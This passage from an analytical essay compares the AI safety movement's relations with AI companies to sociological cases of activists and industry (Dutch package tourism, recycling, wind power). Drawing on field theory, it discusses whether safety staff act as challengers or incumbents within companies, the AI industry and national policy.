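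Until 1997 the campaign consisted of scattered outside groups that the tour operators largely ignored. After that the two sides worked together much more closely, through a joint platform and shared projects. In 2003 the trade association made an environmental scheme a condition of membership. Each firm had to write a policy and a plan, appoint a qualified coordinator and drop unethical products from its range. An independent foundation awarded the certificates. By 2010 the association's members had about 85 to 90 per cent of the organised holiday market. These changes happened without strong demand from customers or great pressure from the government.

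The researchers think this happened because by the late 1990s the movement was organised enough to threaten the firms and offer them a market, but still loose enough for the firms to join in and shape it. The leading firms tried to co-opt the movement but failed to absorb it, because many different people were carrying ideas between the two sides, and the firms changed as well. Van Wijk and colleagues call this mutual co-optation. It sped up change but made it less radical than the activists had wanted. HKUST (2014), the university where one of the researchers works, introduces the study by asking what makes a "win:win solution" possible. That description may be generous, because van Wijk and colleagues could not say what share of the holidays sold were sustainable. The study is therefore better evidence that the industry changed its rules than that it did less damage.

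AI safety has followed a similar course. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both published safety frameworks within about eight months of Anthropic's. The companies turned the movement's demand for a halt into a proposal for evaluators and a slower pace. AI safety also had many go-betweens, including Christiano, Holden Karnofsky and Jaan Tallinn.

Tourism differs from AI in two important ways. Dutch holidaymakers valued the association's brand, so a firm had a good reason to keep its certificate, but no comparable association exists that could expel an AI company. Compromise is also safer in tourism. A tour operator that carries out half of a plan to protect beaches probably does about half as much good, but a six-month pause may do very little if making a model safe takes a year.

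The recycling movement helped to build the recycling industry. Van Wijk and colleagues, summarising research by Michael Lounsbury and others, write that activists first fought the waste companies, but later made contacts in the industry, negotiated changes in public policy and promoted the for-profit recycling that the companies favoured. OpenAI also started with a public-spirited purpose and moved towards a commercial form that a large company would pay for. But the recycling activists wanted people to recycle, and people now do, whereas the part of OpenAI's work that survived best was building AGI, which its founders had thought extremely dangerous.

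The environmental movement opened a market for others in wind power. Environmental groups helped bring about regulations that encouraged start-ups, though wind remained a niche with less than 1 per cent of its industry's sales in the period studied. A movement can tell itself that a niche company does little harm if its ideals slip, but it can't say the same of a company of Anthropic's size.

The table puts these cases beside the AI ones. "Critics" means whoever was challenging the field at the start.

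| Case | Did power change hands? | Did the critics' idea become dominant? | Account that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| American takeovers, 1980s | Yes, from managers to investors | Yes | Invasion and transformation |
| Dutch package holidays | Not much | In a milder form | Mutual co-optation |
| Recycling | Not much | In its profit-making form | Mutual co-optation |
| DeepMind | No, Google kept control | AGI did, independent control did not | Merger |
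| OpenAI | Yes, with Microsoft's money | AGI did, stepping aside did not | Invasion, then Selznick on the 2023 board |
| Anthropic | Yes, with Amazon's and Google's money | AGI did, pausing only in part | Offshoot that became an incumbent |
| Safety staff | No | In a milder form | Tempered radicals |
| MIRI and the street protesters | No | No | Ordinary challengers |

### Values, and change from the top

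In *Putting Values and Institutions Back into the Theory of Strategic Action Fields*, Goldstone and Useem (2012) criticize Fligstein and McAdam for describing how people compete for advantage but leaving out what those people believe in. They give the example of school and college accreditation, in which volunteers from one institution inspect another. This works only if the volunteers care about standards. The example comes from the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe, who imagined sending out volunteer inspectors in the southern Italy that the political scientist Edward Banfield described, where loyalty to the family came before everything else. Stinchcombe implied that these inspectors would not keep to the standards without threats.

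OpenAI's old board had a similar problem. It was formally a powerful governance unit, but most of the staff did not accept its judgement. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, also emphasised culture when he resigned in the autumn of 2026, arguing that people had to look deeper than specific rules or new laws. Mowshowitz agrees in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, because people determined to get round a rule will usually find a way.

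Goldstone and Useem's other main objection is about who starts change. Fligstein and McAdam's fifteenth proposition is that incumbents defend the status quo, so a new idea of the field will come from a challenger or an invader. Goldstone and Useem call this "plainly false". Gorbachev, for example, began reforming the Soviet Union well before challengers had any impact. In their view, people at the top often start reforms because the existing rules have stopped working, and challengers rise up when the reforms expose weakness. They had also studied prison riots and found that it was not enough for prisoners to organise. Riots happened where wardens, their staff and the state government disagreed, which led prisoners to think that someone in authority might respond.

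The events of autumn 2026 fit this better than they fit the fifteenth proposition. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI asked for slower development, and disputes inside their companies led lawmakers to listen to outsiders. Nate Soares of MIRI had struggled to get their attention. Soon after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, Soares went to see one member of Congress and, by his account, about six came in to ask him questions.

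Fligstein and McAdam replied that the theory can be tested and that their forthcoming book would deal with values, according to the sociologist Rojas (2012) in *fligstein/mcadam vs. goldstone/useem*. Rojas found some of this plausible but thought they had underestimated the point about elites. The book, *A Theory of Fields*, has a chapter on what they call the "existential function of the social", the human need for meaning and for belonging to a group.

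Goldstone and Useem also overstate their case when they say the original article entirely neglects the subjective side of social life. Several of its propositions are about identity. But Fligstein and McAdam treat an identity mostly as something a skilled leader creates to win people's cooperation. That helps explain how Altman kept the loyalty of his staff, but not why Anthropic's founders kept a chatbot off the market in 2022 or why O'Callahan left Google. To explain those decisions, we need to know that they were afraid of AI, which we can't learn from their position in the field.

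The complaint that the theory is hard to test is also fair. Goldstone and Useem point out that a phrase like "actions of the state" could cover almost anything. The idea of nested fields has the same weakness unless researchers decide in advance which fields to study and how to measure a person's standing in each.

### The same people in three fields

The safety-minded staff of the leading AI companies are active in their own company, in the AI industry and in national policy. In each of these fields, their resources, their control over the rules and their allies in government indicate whether they are incumbents or challengers.

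The AI industry and national AI policy are different kinds of field. Zietsma and colleagues reviewed 110 studies and complained that researchers often treat dissimilar things as the same. They separate fields built around an industry, such as AI, from fields built around an issue, such as national AI policy. In an issue field, opponents have to deal with one another without sharing any beliefs, as chemical manufacturers and environmentalists do. The review leaves out relations inside a single organisation, but Fligstein and McAdam count those as fields too.

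**The company.** The best public figures on staff come from the columnist Parmy Olson. The laboratories would not tell her how many people they had working on safety, so she asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to search LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. It found 373 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees, or about 3.4 per cent at most. Olson (2026) published the estimate in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, and the full column also appeared as Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*

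The estimate may be too low or too high. Glass.ai could not count people whose safety work left no public trace. It also counted temporary fellows, people rewarded for finding bugs, and staff who protect users' mental health, so the number working on the risk of extinction may have been far lower than 373. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the figures were too low but would not give their own. Anthropic said the estimate of 119 for its staff "materially understates" the number whose job is to reduce risks from advanced AI.

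Published research is another possible measure, but an imperfect one. A reader of the forum post *how much of ai labs research is safety* objected that the laboratories publish little of their work on making language models more capable, while DeepMind publishes a lot of unrelated science. By this measure, a laboratory that kept more of its other work secret would appear to care more about safety.

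The number of people working on something is a poor guide to its influence. Olson mentions that about a dozen people, at a company of about 4,000, did most of the work on AlphaFold, and that one person was the main author of the constitution for Anthropic's Claude. She uses these examples to argue that technology companies get a lot of good publicity from very little effort.

Safety staff have less control over the rules at OpenAI than at Anthropic. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, says OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in simultaneous meetings and gave each a different reason. OpenAI later cited a more serious breach of trust but would not say what it was. Anthropic's founders share the researchers' fears and control the company. Mowshowitz finds a much greater sense of responsibility among Anthropic's technical staff, but he says a good part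 of the company seems to think it will muddle through.

Staff can also threaten to leave. Wiblin thinks the companies fear their employees will come to see them as the "bad guys", which would make hiring harder. The threat is strongest when many people make it together, and OpenAI's staff have done that only once, to bring Altman back.

In the AI industry, the same researchers are incumbents. They have access to models that academics and outside evaluators see late or never, and they have the computers to work on them. They help write the safety frameworks that other companies copy. Their employers have some influence in Washington, but the relationship is uneven. Anthropic signed an accord at the White House seven months after the government declared it a risk to the defence supply chain.

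In national policy, safety staff are challengers, though they get meetings that most campaigners don't. They have expert knowledge and a sympathetic public. One national poll that Mowshowitz cites found that nearly eight in ten Americans wanted to slow or stop AI development. But when the pollster David Shor ranked 39 issues by their importance to voters, AI came 22nd, even after a sharp rise. Some members of Congress support the safety staff, but the president does not.

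| Field | Resources | Control of the rules | Allies in government | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Few colleagues, some hard to replace | Weak at OpenAI, stronger at Anthropic | Two state attorneys general set conditions for OpenAI | Challengers at OpenAI, nearer to incumbents at Anthropic |
| The AI industry | The best models and computers | They help to write what others copy | Uneven | Incumbents |
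| National policy | Expertise and public sympathy | Little | Some in Congress, not the president | Challengers with good access |

A company can also be both challenger and incumbent in the same field. In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic was privately circulating a draft federal law on AI. According to Wiblin, the draft would have let the government halt the training of a model only if the commerce secretary persuaded one court in Washington that the danger was imminent and that nothing milder would work. The order would have lapsed after 45 days. The draft would also have stopped states from requiring companies to publish safety plans, report incidents or submit to independent tests.

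Anthropic acted as a challenger when it asked for a power to stop dangerous training, though the president had shown no wish for it, and as an incumbent when it proposed taking away powers that the states already had. Wiblin understands why Anthropic did not want to give wide discretion to an administration that had attacked it, but thinks Anthropic could have let state attorneys general go to the same court. After heavy criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite the part of its proposal about the states.

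Wiblin says it was very hard for people inside Anthropic to object to the draft because the company was circulating it in private. A safety researcher there who wants strong laws therefore has a say in national policy partly through an employer that may be asking for weaker ones.

A researcher who succeeds in one field can also lose something in another. People who stay at a company keep their access to its models, but Mowshowitz says that current employees are discouraged from speaking publicly about the risk of extinction. Those who leave can speak freely but soon know less about the models. Robinson worked on every major safety report at OpenAI until he resigned. He then explained his worries on *The Ezra Klein Show*, to a far larger audience than reads safety reports, but he no longer helps write those reports.
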